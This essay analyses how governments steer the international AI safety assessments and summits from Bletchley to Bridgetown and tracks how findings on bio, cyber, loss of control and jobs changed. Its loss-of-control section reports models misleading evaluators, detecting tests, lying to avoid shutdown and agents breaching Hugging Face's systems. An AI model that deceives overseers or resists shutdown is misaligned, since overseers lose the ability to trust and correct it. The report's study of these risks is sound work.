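Any government can try to change the questions that the two AI assessments address, even though none can edit their findings. Agenda-setting means influencing which subjects a forum takes up, in what order and under what name. It suits a hedging state because the state can do it without endorsing an assessment or openly disputing the evidence. For example, a delegate can ask for more work on farming or schools without denying that AI could help someone build a weapon. But experts and diplomats have limited time, so more work on one subject leaves less time for others.

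### The levers

A summit's host decides whom to invite, picks the themes and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. In June 2026, France used its G7 presidency to bring executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with heads of government in Évian. Brookings calls the invitation unprecedented and sees it as part of a French strategy, dating from the 2025 Paris summit, of putting market leaders alongside governments.

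Setting an agenda also means deciding which topics to drop. A month before the Évian summit, officials had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which AI developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. At the summit, the leaders adopted nine declarations, including a call for a safer digital space for minors, but did not mention the process in any of their texts.

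A government can describe a problem in its own terms with little effort. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the advisory body that recommended creating the UN Panel, gives the titles of the two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The American resolution was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the Chinese one was about "capacity-building". Both passed without a vote, so governments can quote whichever description of the problem suits them and say that everyone agreed to it.

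The order of topics matters most when a body may run out of time. The UN Panel will have published only two annual reports when the General Assembly first considers the Panel's future, so it may never cover a subject that its members leave for the third.

A government that can't get its way in an existing forum may found its own. It then controls the venue, the name, the topics and their order from the start, but it has to persuade other states to join.

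### From "Safety" to "Impact"

Successive hosts of the AI summits used these levers. Rishi Sunak's government wanted Britain to lead international work on AI safety, and it kept the 2023 Bletchley summit small and its subject narrow. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including both great powers. The participants were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they resolved to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which became the Safety Report's task.

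The declaration also covered bias, privacy and consumer-level harms such as deceptive content, and welcomed policies to help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building". Later hosts therefore shifted the emphasis among existing subjects more than they added new ones.

South Korea, which hosted the next summit jointly with Britain in May 2024, gave innovation and inclusion the same priority as safety. This broader agenda did not make the text on severe risk any vaguer. The ministers' statement went further on severe risk than the Bletchley text had, because it included a plan for risk thresholds.

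The summit agenda became vaguer about severe risk in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete, and as the summit began he announced plans for about €109 billion of spending on AI in France. France named the meeting the AI Action Summit, chaired it jointly with India and organised it around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, with no separate theme for severe risk.

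The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and so did Britain, which had started the summit series. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The British government denied that it was following Washington. The Americans objected to too much regulation, while the British objected partly to too little substance. Later the same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, dropping the word it had chosen for the Bletchley summit.

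Refusing to sign doesn't seem to have gained Britain much. The next declaration, in Delhi, was no stronger on national security. Britain had more influence through work it already controlled, above all the secretariat of the Safety Report, than by refusing to sign a text that someone else was drafting.

India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and presented it as the first in the series to take place in the global South. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. The Indian government wanted developing countries to get more of the benefits of AI and of the resources needed to build it. An agenda about adoption also suited companies and governments that wanted to sell AI products. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (quoted in Basu's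 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

| Summit | What the main text says about severe risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, "Safety", 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Governments will develop thresholds for severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
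| Paris, "Action", 2025 | Nothing on weapons or loss of control | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| Delhi, "Impact", 2026 | No commitments on severe risk, only voluntary projects | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |

The signature totals in the table don't show whether governments sign more readily when a text leaves out severe risk, because the later hosts also invited many more countries. The great powers' choices are more informative. Only the Bletchley and Delhi texts have both American and Chinese signatures. The Bletchley text contains the plainest warning of catastrophe in the series and the Delhi text contains almost none, but neither set signatories a specific task with a deadline, as the Seoul statement did. Judging from this small sample, a great power can accept an alarming description of AI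 as long as the text doesn't commit it to anything specific. That is encouraging for a scientific assessment, which describes risks without requiring governments to act.

The change of theme also had little visible effect on the Safety Report, though the hosts did change what governments declared. The report's two full editions came out shortly before the Paris and Delhi summits, and the second focused more on frontier risks as the summits moved away from them.

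### The demand for capacity-building

China has centred its AI diplomacy at the UN on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and oversee AI. Basu says China's 2024 resolution connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which has eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies, and holds events and seminars.

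China's demand was already common among developing countries. According to the United Nations record, Uruguay's delegate spoke on behalf of the Group of 77 when the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members in February 2026. The delegate said the bloc had long wanted international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and linked the technology to public services, education and health. Iran's delegate said that the voice of developing countries "must be heard". China made its "core issue" request at the same meeting, and also asked the Panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development in its methods and output.

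Governments in general shared this priority in the UN's consultations before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Brookings reports that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The ranking doesn't show how large the gap was, and a ministry that put safety second may still take it seriously. But it does mean that a body answering to governments will hear more about capacity than one that listens mainly to researchers and civil society.

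The governments had practical reasons for their choice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A government without such a team can do little with a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks, however good the evidence behind it.

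Basu thinks Beijing has its own reasons for promoting the subject. Training programmes and cheap infrastructure extend the reach of Chinese companies, while UN resolutions make China's state-centred approach to technology look normal. He warns that a Chinese language model might censor political content wherever customers ran it. But he finds that developing countries take the products and attend the seminars without adopting the ideology. By supporting something that most UN members already want, China gains goodwill and a say over the agenda without taking a position on how dangerous frontier AI is.

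### Did it change the UN Panel's work?

The Panel divided its July 2026 report into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The members dealt with capacity-building and severe risk in several places, though neither is one of the seven. The eight headline findings better show the balance between the two. Three are about the uneven spread of AI, the capacity to influence its development, and the conditions countries need before it becomes useful. Two are about the difficulty of measuring AI systems and of keeping control over autonomous ones. The remaining three cover the concentration of AI development, the erosion of a shared reality, and human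 rights.

By this rough count, capacity got slightly more space than control, but it did not displace the warnings. The central message of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported this in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

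The members also took capacity to include safety. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined the AI divide as a gap in both access and the capacity to influence how AI develops. To help close it, the panel suggested measures such as creating national and regional AI safety institutes and seconding technical staff to regulators. It found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local conditions. A fraud in East Africa, for instance, might use mobile money services and local languages that the developer never tested. A country that can test models in its own languages would therefore add to the evidence on risk and protect its own people.

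The clearest sign of outside influence is the order of the Panel's short thematic briefs. In August, Brookings listed the planned subjects as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The first brief, in September, was instead about loss of control. The second, on capacity-building, came out in November, just before a UN summit in Barbados where developing countries' access to AI was a main topic.

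Requests from governments may have moved capacity-building up the list, but the summit alone would have been a good reason to publish then. Either way, the environment and child safety had to wait, while the brief on loss of control had already come out.

According to the UN Innovation Network, the November brief finds that countries can gain AI capacity without developing frontier models, and that AI applications built for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and agriculture. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The Panel considers spending on data especially worthwhile because a country can reuse good data, although few investors currently pay for it. The Panel also says that "effective guardrails" should be in place for frontier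 models before and during deployment.

The second route could still lead to a conflict over findings. Open models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and the developer can't cut off access. But the July report also found that others can remove an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't monitor or stop misuse. If many governments come to depend on open models, they will have a reason to resist any finding that some of them are too dangerous to release. China would have the same reason, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. So far, the Panel has stated both the benefits and the dangers of open models. A later report that kept the benefits but left out the dangers would be much stronger evidence of damage than a brief on capacity-building.

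The Panel's experts may also have widened the diplomats' agenda. In July, Brookings held a discussion of the summer's summits under rules that keep the speakers anonymous. Some participants thought the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to include safety and security.

### Rival forums

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Two months before the signing, Basu wrote that he expected China to use the organisation to settle common positions among its members and then take them to the UN. He also expected the organisation to expand China's network of AI cooperation centres, which already includes one for the BRICS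 group of emerging economies and one with Laos.

Basu wrote at the time that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. The 29 signatures show that some countries now back them, but far fewer than the 134 in the Group of 77. China reaches a much larger audience with the same message at the UN, which may be why it works through both the UN and its own institutions.

The main American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten new partners joined at its second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. American officials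 are also offering grants of $1 million to $50 million. Some of the money is for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, which would start with a trial in Panama's ports.

Neither Pax Silica nor China's organisation produces a shared assessment of AI risk, so for now they compete with the two existing assessments for attention, not over findings. Pax Silica offers its members money and better access to supply chains, and China's organisation will probably offer training and infrastructure, while a scientific panel can offer only information. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI might reasonably send them to the two forums instead of the panel. The forums also encourage different views of the problem, with Pax Silica treating AI as a supply chain to secure and China's organisation treating it as a development tool to share.

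So far, few countries seem to have treated membership as a choice between camps. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the UN Panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue. Both joined Pax Silica in June. The EU joined too, and two weeks later called in its Geneva speech for a credible and independent scientific baseline. If Washington or Shanghai made membership conditional on staying out of other forums, that could do much more damage to a shared assessment.

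### Smaller states bring safety back

Countries without frontier developers have fewer sources of leverage, but they can host meetings and gather signatures. On 21 September 2026, as leaders met at the UN in New York, Finland and Norway jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France and India were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

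The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy frontier models, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. These are policy proposals, not findings, and they go well beyond the summit declarations. The signatories also make a concession to the wider agenda by calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

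Its founding signatories have since tried to keep the subject on the agenda. Norway will make frontier safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain, which was not among them, agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

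France changed its emphasis as well. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris on 9 November, 21 months after the Action Summit, and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed what France calls the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets.

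The EU could make that threat more credible than any single European country could, because AI companies want access to its market. But in the summer of 2026 it delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the transparency rules took effect on time. The EU has consistently supported independent science and the Finnish-Norwegian call, but it has been less consistently willing to impose burdens on developers.

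#### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. They put "safety" back in the title of a major AI meeting and combined it with the concerns of developing countries. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text. Before the meeting, the UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, so both great powers apparently planned to attend with little risk of having to commit themselves.

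Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Xinhua, 2026). She also wanted buyers to be able to shut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale" (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, allAfrica, 2026). Barbados is too small a customer to win that condition alone, but a group of countries buying together might.

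Participants called for more investment in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they suggested shared regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. António Guterres used the occasion to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

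Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call. Finland had an interest in saying so, and the meeting's formal call was mainly about investment. Still, smaller states had got both subjects onto one agenda within a few months, without leadership from Washington or Beijing. Events helped them. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that September, compared with three in 2017, and the Finnish-Norwegian text refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real systems. The same appeal would probably not have attracted 32 states a year earlier.

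### Dilution or a reason to stay?

A wider agenda can draw attention away from severe risk. At the opening of the Geneva dialogue, Guterres asked governments for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable energy for every AI data centre by 2030. Each request may be sensible, but a minister with a day and a half in Geneva can't pursue all of them and will tend to start with the ones that please voters at home. A long agenda also makes hedging easier, because a great power can get credit for cooperating by speaking warmly about training and languages, without ever responding to the evidence on loss of control.

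The opposite argument, for covering more than frontier risk, starts from the 118 countries that had no part in the major AI governance initiatives. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Most of these governments have no frontier developers to regulate and few people who could test a model. An assessment that dealt only with frontier risk would describe a danger they could do little about, and they would have little reason to defend it when money ran short. The General Assembly can decide whether the Panel continues, and each of them has one vote there, as the United States does.

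The record so far favours the second argument. In Seoul, ministers widened the agenda while becoming more specific about severe risk. The UN Panel, which has the broader mandate of the two assessments, published a stark brief on loss of control two months before its brief on capacity. The Paris summit is the best example of dilution, but the dilution affected a declaration and did not change the Safety Report's contents.

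The effects of funding capacity depend on what governments mean by the term. Funding for testing models, reporting incidents and training regulators would give more countries a use for findings about risk, and some would produce their own evidence. Funding computing power alone would do less for safety and could make governments more dependent on whichever great power supplied the chips or models.

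A wider agenda can't keep every country in the UN process. It gives developing countries a reason to stay and China a reason to keep supporting the process. But it offers the United States very little, because American officials object to the UN having any role in AI.

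## Have the findings held as participation changed?

The United States withheld its support from the second Safety Report and voted against the members of the UN Panel. If those decisions weakened the findings, the published wording should show some of the damage. The UK government published the first full Safety Report in January 2025, before the Trump administration had taken a position on it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the account of capabilities and risks that October, and the UK government published a second update, on safeguards, in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026, and the UN Panel's preliminary report came out in July.

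Biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on jobs recur throughout the series. Unlike the IPCC, neither body attaches a standard level of confidence to its findings, so readers have to judge confidence from the verbs, the evidence and the stated doubts.

### Biological misuse

In January 2025, the main question was whether AI gave a would-be attacker more help than an internet search. Earlier models had not, but OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, wrote plans for reproducing known biological threats that evaluators rated above plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. OpenAI then raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The UK government's January edition contains large caveats about the 72% result. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with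 a model's help, and governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

By October, there was more evidence about laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which language models solved problems with virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested. They concluded that AI systems "could soon assist" people who wanted to develop biological weapons, but called the evidence limited and contested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released new models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out such misuse through their own tests. That does not show that the danger exists, since poor tests could also leave a company unable to rule it out.

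The UK government's November update reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past the safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts, but it did not reassess the risk.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. They were still unsure how much the difficulty of getting materials holds attackers back. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the full edition also found substantial uncertainty about how much the real-world risk had grown. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI was progressively lowering the expertise needed, but it listed biological misuse among subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The panel considered only non-state actors because its mandate excludes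 military matters.

Over 18 months, the assessments became more definite about what the models can do, but remained almost as uncertain about how much more likely an attack had become.

### Cyberattacks

The account of cyberattacks changed most. According to the UK government's January edition, AI systems could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. Models working without guidance failed every competition challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored groups were using AI mostly for supporting work such as translating technical papers and fixing scripts.

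The October update included results from a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One AI system found 77% of the synthetic flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Bengio and colleagues also cited a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" (by the centre's definition, a probability of at least 95%) make attacks more effective by 2027. They still thought AI systems were seriously weak at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance.

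In February, Bengio and colleagues summarised what appears to be the same contest result as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Leaving out "synthetic" makes the result sound stronger without any new evidence. A government trying to play down the risk would have wanted it to sound weaker.

The UN Panel had much more dramatic evidence by July, most of it about Anthropic's Mythos model. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced preview models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models.

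None of the assessments settles whether attackers or defenders gain more. According to the January assessment, AI would favour attackers only under certain conditions, for instance if hospitals and small firms could not afford the defensive tools. The UN Panel likewise observed that the same ability lets defenders repair a flaw and attackers exploit it. Evidence about capability has grown greatly, but it has not reduced the uncertainty about the net effect.

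### Loss of control

The UK government's January 2025 edition defined loss of control as "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this, but wide disagreement about the next several years, with some experts considering the scenario implausible and others likely.

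In October, Bengio and colleagues added a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and other research suggested that the models were not yet good enough at deception to do harm in ordinary use. In February, Bengio and colleagues still said that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But in their summary they no longer called the scenarios hypothetical or set out the range of expert opinion, and they warned that dangerous abilities could now go undetected before release.

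The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not repeat the reassurance. It found that deception was "increasingly observed in practice" and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions was accumulating. Its source for the claim that models had lied and cheated to avoid being shut down was a 2024 survey, which predates all five texts. Some of the stronger language therefore reflects a different judgement of old evidence. The Panel had better evidence by September, when its first brief dealt with the agents that had breached Hugging Face's systems.

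### Jobs

The UK government's January edition said that AI had the "potential" to automate a very wide range of tasks and warned that many people could lose their current jobs. Many economists expected new jobs to offset some or even all of the losses. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that many workers had adopted AI but overall employment and wages had changed little, although one study suggested that young people in jobs heavily exposed to AI were already faring worse.

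In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing. In July, the UN Panel reported a relative decline in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Danish data. It also warned that some companies exaggerate AI's role in their layoffs.

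Forecasts differed even more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited one estimate that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In another scenario, output rises tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. The Panel found that there is not yet enough research to draw a clear conclusion about the labour market.

### The findings side by side

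| Finding | January 2025 | October and November 2025 | February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Some ability to instruct; use to novices untested | Could soon help; safeguards added but often beatable | Expert-level instructions; effect of material barriers unclear | Expertise threshold falling; extent of risk poorly understood | Firmer on capability, little change on danger |
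| Cyberattack | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | Strong contest results; weak at whole attacks | Criminals and state-linked groups actively using AI | Models find many unknown flaws on their own | Much stronger |
| Loss of control | Hypothetical; experts widely divided | Misleading behaviour in a few laboratory studies | Still beyond current systems; testing less reliable | Deception seen in practice; no reliable means of control | Stronger, with less disagreement recorded |
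| Jobs | Large potential effects; losses may be offset | Wide adoption, little overall effect | No overall effect; some early-career decline | Results differ by country; no clear conclusion | More detailed, still divided |

### Did losing American support weaken the text?

These four findings show no sign of having weakened as participation changed. The warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control grew stronger, as did the account of what models can do in biology. The wording on jobs became more specific but no more alarming or reassuring.

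The range of subjects did change. The February edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, while the UN Panel covered all of those except copyright in some depth and added children's rights, education and farming. The February edition's choice of cuts does not suggest an effort to please Washington. The Trump administration had already told scientists working with NIST to stop listing both "AI fairness" and "AI safety" among their skills, yet the February edition dropped bias and kept safety at its centre.

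This comparison can't show what caused the changes, or what would have happened with American support. AI systems improved throughout the period, so honest writers would have strengthened several findings anyway. The United States also commented on drafts of the February edition before declining to back it. Its comments may have softened some sentences or corrected real mistakes, but outsiders can't tell without the drafts.

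The UN Panel also has a different mandate and mostly different members, so its July report is not a third edition of the Safety Report. It is not a fully independent check either, because at least five of the Panel's 40 members had worked on the January 2025 edition: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Any agreement between the two bodies is partly due to this overlap.

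The Panel's way of reaching agreement probably made its language more cautious. At the United Nations launch briefing, Maria Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the report also plays down disagreement, as its critics complained. The January 2025 summary reported that some experts found loss of control implausible. A government that wanted to dismiss the July report could say, with some justification, that it no longer visibly included their view.

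### What the writers need from states with frontier developers

The wording has held up so far, but the American government could weaken later assessments without editing the text, by withholding evidence. These syntheses depend on other people's tests, and the most informative tests need the cooperation of a developer or its government.

Early access to models is the clearest example. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. But he could say little about the model's real-world abilities, because there was no public information about them. A testing body that had worked with o3 before its announcement could have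 told the writers more.

Some tests also need access to a model's internals. For example, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that outsiders need deeper access than developers usually allow to check such a detector on a closed model. This access matters more now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

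Writers also need to know how a test worked. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on simulated tasks about mass-producing a biological agent and 80% on tasks about delivering one. These scores are alarming, but OpenAI did not publish details of the tests, so the January writers could not judge how well the tests captured the practical difficulties. Government specialists with security clearance could judge this, though they might not be free to share their conclusions.

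Incident data is the other large gap. The developer is usually the first to learn that someone has misused its model, and much of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking comes from companies' own reports. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases of AI incidents, and providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious ones. These sources cover only what somebody notices and reports. Developers know even less about how openly released models are used, because people can run them on their own machines.

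#### The network of testing institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes could supply some of this evidence. Its members work on common ways to test AI systems, so its new name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, fits fairly well.

Common methods make results easier to compare, which helps anyone writing a synthesis. But members that agree on how to run a test don't have to share what they find. The UN Panel listed the network among several forums that it considered "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called for more sustained discussions between developers, governments and scientists. The network has one political advantage over both assessments, because the Trump administration stayed in it.

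#### American testing and Executive Order 14409

The United States has better access to AI models than any other government. Its testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five leading developers to examine their models before release. This testing could produce the evidence that an international assessment lacks. But the agreements are between American companies and an American agency, and they give an international panel no right to the results.

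Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified, which makes the situation less clear to outsiders.

For a scientific panel, the secrecy may be a bigger problem than the voluntary access. Suppose a new model comes out and nobody mentions a government review. Officials may have decided it was not capable enough to qualify, its developer may have declined the invitation, or officials may have examined it and found something serious. The panel could not tell these cases apart, so it could not treat the government's silence as evidence of safety.

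The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, and a list of the abilities that worry officials would be useful to foreign intelligence services. The government could still publish the number of models it had examined and a general description of the results, and a panel could use even this limited information.

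### Evidence that does not depend on Washington

How much an assessment loses without American cooperation depends on the subject, and it loses least on jobs. The UN Panel drew on university research, Danish data and studies by international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, none of which required a security clearance. The Panel did call for developers to give national statistical offices more access, because companies know most about how people use their products.

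Evidence on cyberattacks comes from a wide range of sources. The DARPA contest was public, so the Safety Report could take one of its best-known results from an American military agency even though the American government withheld its backing. Britain's cybersecurity agency supplied the forecast, and Mozilla published its own figures on Firefox. But the July account of Mythos relied heavily on Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful.

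Biological misuse is the hardest subject to study from outside. The Safety Report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and in the October update, all five sources on how AI could help someone build a pathogen have one. Bengio and colleagues also warned that many studies in this field lacked peer review or independent replication. If companies stopped publishing these tests, the assessments would have few other sources to use, and the governments that know more would be unlikely to share what they know.

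Openly released models offer a partial way around the problem. Any institute can download one and test it without asking a company or a government. The UK government's November update put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo could learn roughly what last year's best closed models could do. That evidence would be solid, but it would come months after people had started using the closed models.

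Other countries' institutes can fill part of that gap. The British institute tests leading models, and most of the Safety Report's secretariat works there, so the writers are close to people with relevant experience. But its testers depend on access that American companies choose to give. If Washington discouraged those companies from cooperating abroad, Britain would have little power to make them continue.

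### How quickly the findings age

The findings can also become outdated even when every government takes part. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could do some coding tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year before. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. The two figures don't conflict, because the October one is for tasks that the systems complete half the time and the February one is for tasks they complete reliably.

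By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The length was two hours in October 2025, so reaching an eight-hour working day took two doublings in 14 months, or one every seven months. That is at the slow end of the four- to seven-month range that the UN Panel cites, and tasks longer than a day would imply a faster rate. The trend in the reports was about right, but the half-hour figure badly underestimates current models.

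The evidence in these reports ages mostly after publication, while readers wait for the next edition. Both full editions of the Safety Report came out about two months after their last evidence, and the UN Panel's July figures ran through May. The table applies the four- to seven-month doubling time to a yearly report whose evidence is two months old at publication.

| When someone reads it | Age of the evidence | Growth in task length since then |
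|---|---|---|
| Publication day | 2 months | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Six months later | 8 months | 2.2 to 4 times |
| Just before the next edition | 14 months | 4 to 11 times |

A full update halfway through the year, prepared equally fast, would keep the evidence no more than eight months old. The largest gap would then be two- to fourfold instead of four- to elevenfold. But the Safety Report's 2025 updates came late in the cycle. Readers waited nine months for the first, then received two updates and a new edition within about four months.

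Some findings will go out of date much more slowly than one might expect from these figures. An openly released model will still be impossible to recall next year, and job statistics change over quarters and years. The finding most likely to go out of date may be the most reassuring one, that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. "Current" meant late 2025. The Hugging Face breach does not disprove the finding, because breaking into a company's systems falls far short of permanently escaping human control. But a minister who relied on the finding in December 2026 would be relying on tests of much weaker models.

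#### Can updates keep up?

Bengio wrote in the October update that AI moves too quickly for a yearly publication to keep pace. Shorter updates help, but they get less scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues thanked five named people for comments on the October text, while the February edition lists dozens of outside organisations as reviewers. The UN Panel's July report, which took about six weeks to write, shows some small signs of haste. Its summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60%, while a later chapter puts the share new since 1940 at roughly 60%, and only for the United States. The discrepancy does not affect any warning about risk, but a hostile government could use it to question the rest of the report.

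The two bodies could reduce the problem by dividing the work. A yearly report suits findings that change slowly and explanations of how strong the evidence is. Short updates can replace the numbers that go out of date fastest, especially if each number comes with the test date and the success rate it is based on. The UN Panel has made a reasonable start, with briefs in September and November and its next full report due in May 2027. But each brief covers one subject, so a finding on another subject could go ten months without revision.

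This schedule is fast enough for decisions that take governments months or years, such as funding a testing institute or drafting a law, but too slow for a decision about one model. At the July briefing, a journalist asked about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Anthropic models that the American government had restricted and then cleared the night before. The Panel's new report described a preview of Mythos from April.

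## What happened when great powers contested earlier scientific assessments?

The AI assessments are only a few years old, so their record can't show how such bodies fare over decades. This section therefore looks at four older cases: the IPCC, a 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests, the UN committee on atomic radiation, and the panels that assess the ozone layer. In all four, powerful states had a strong interest in what the scientists found. The IPCC is still working, but under severe strain. The 1958 conference's most important finding failed within five months, while the radiation committee and the ozone panels have lasted for decades.

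### The IPCC

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 with the support of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. The United States attended every plenary meeting until 2025. Over the past dozen years, governments have disputed the wording of a summary, the status of a finished report, the timetable and the budget.

#### The figures cut in 2014

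In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries, including China. Several developing countries objected. Negotiators were preparing what became the Paris Agreement, and figures like these could support demands that fast-growing economies do more.

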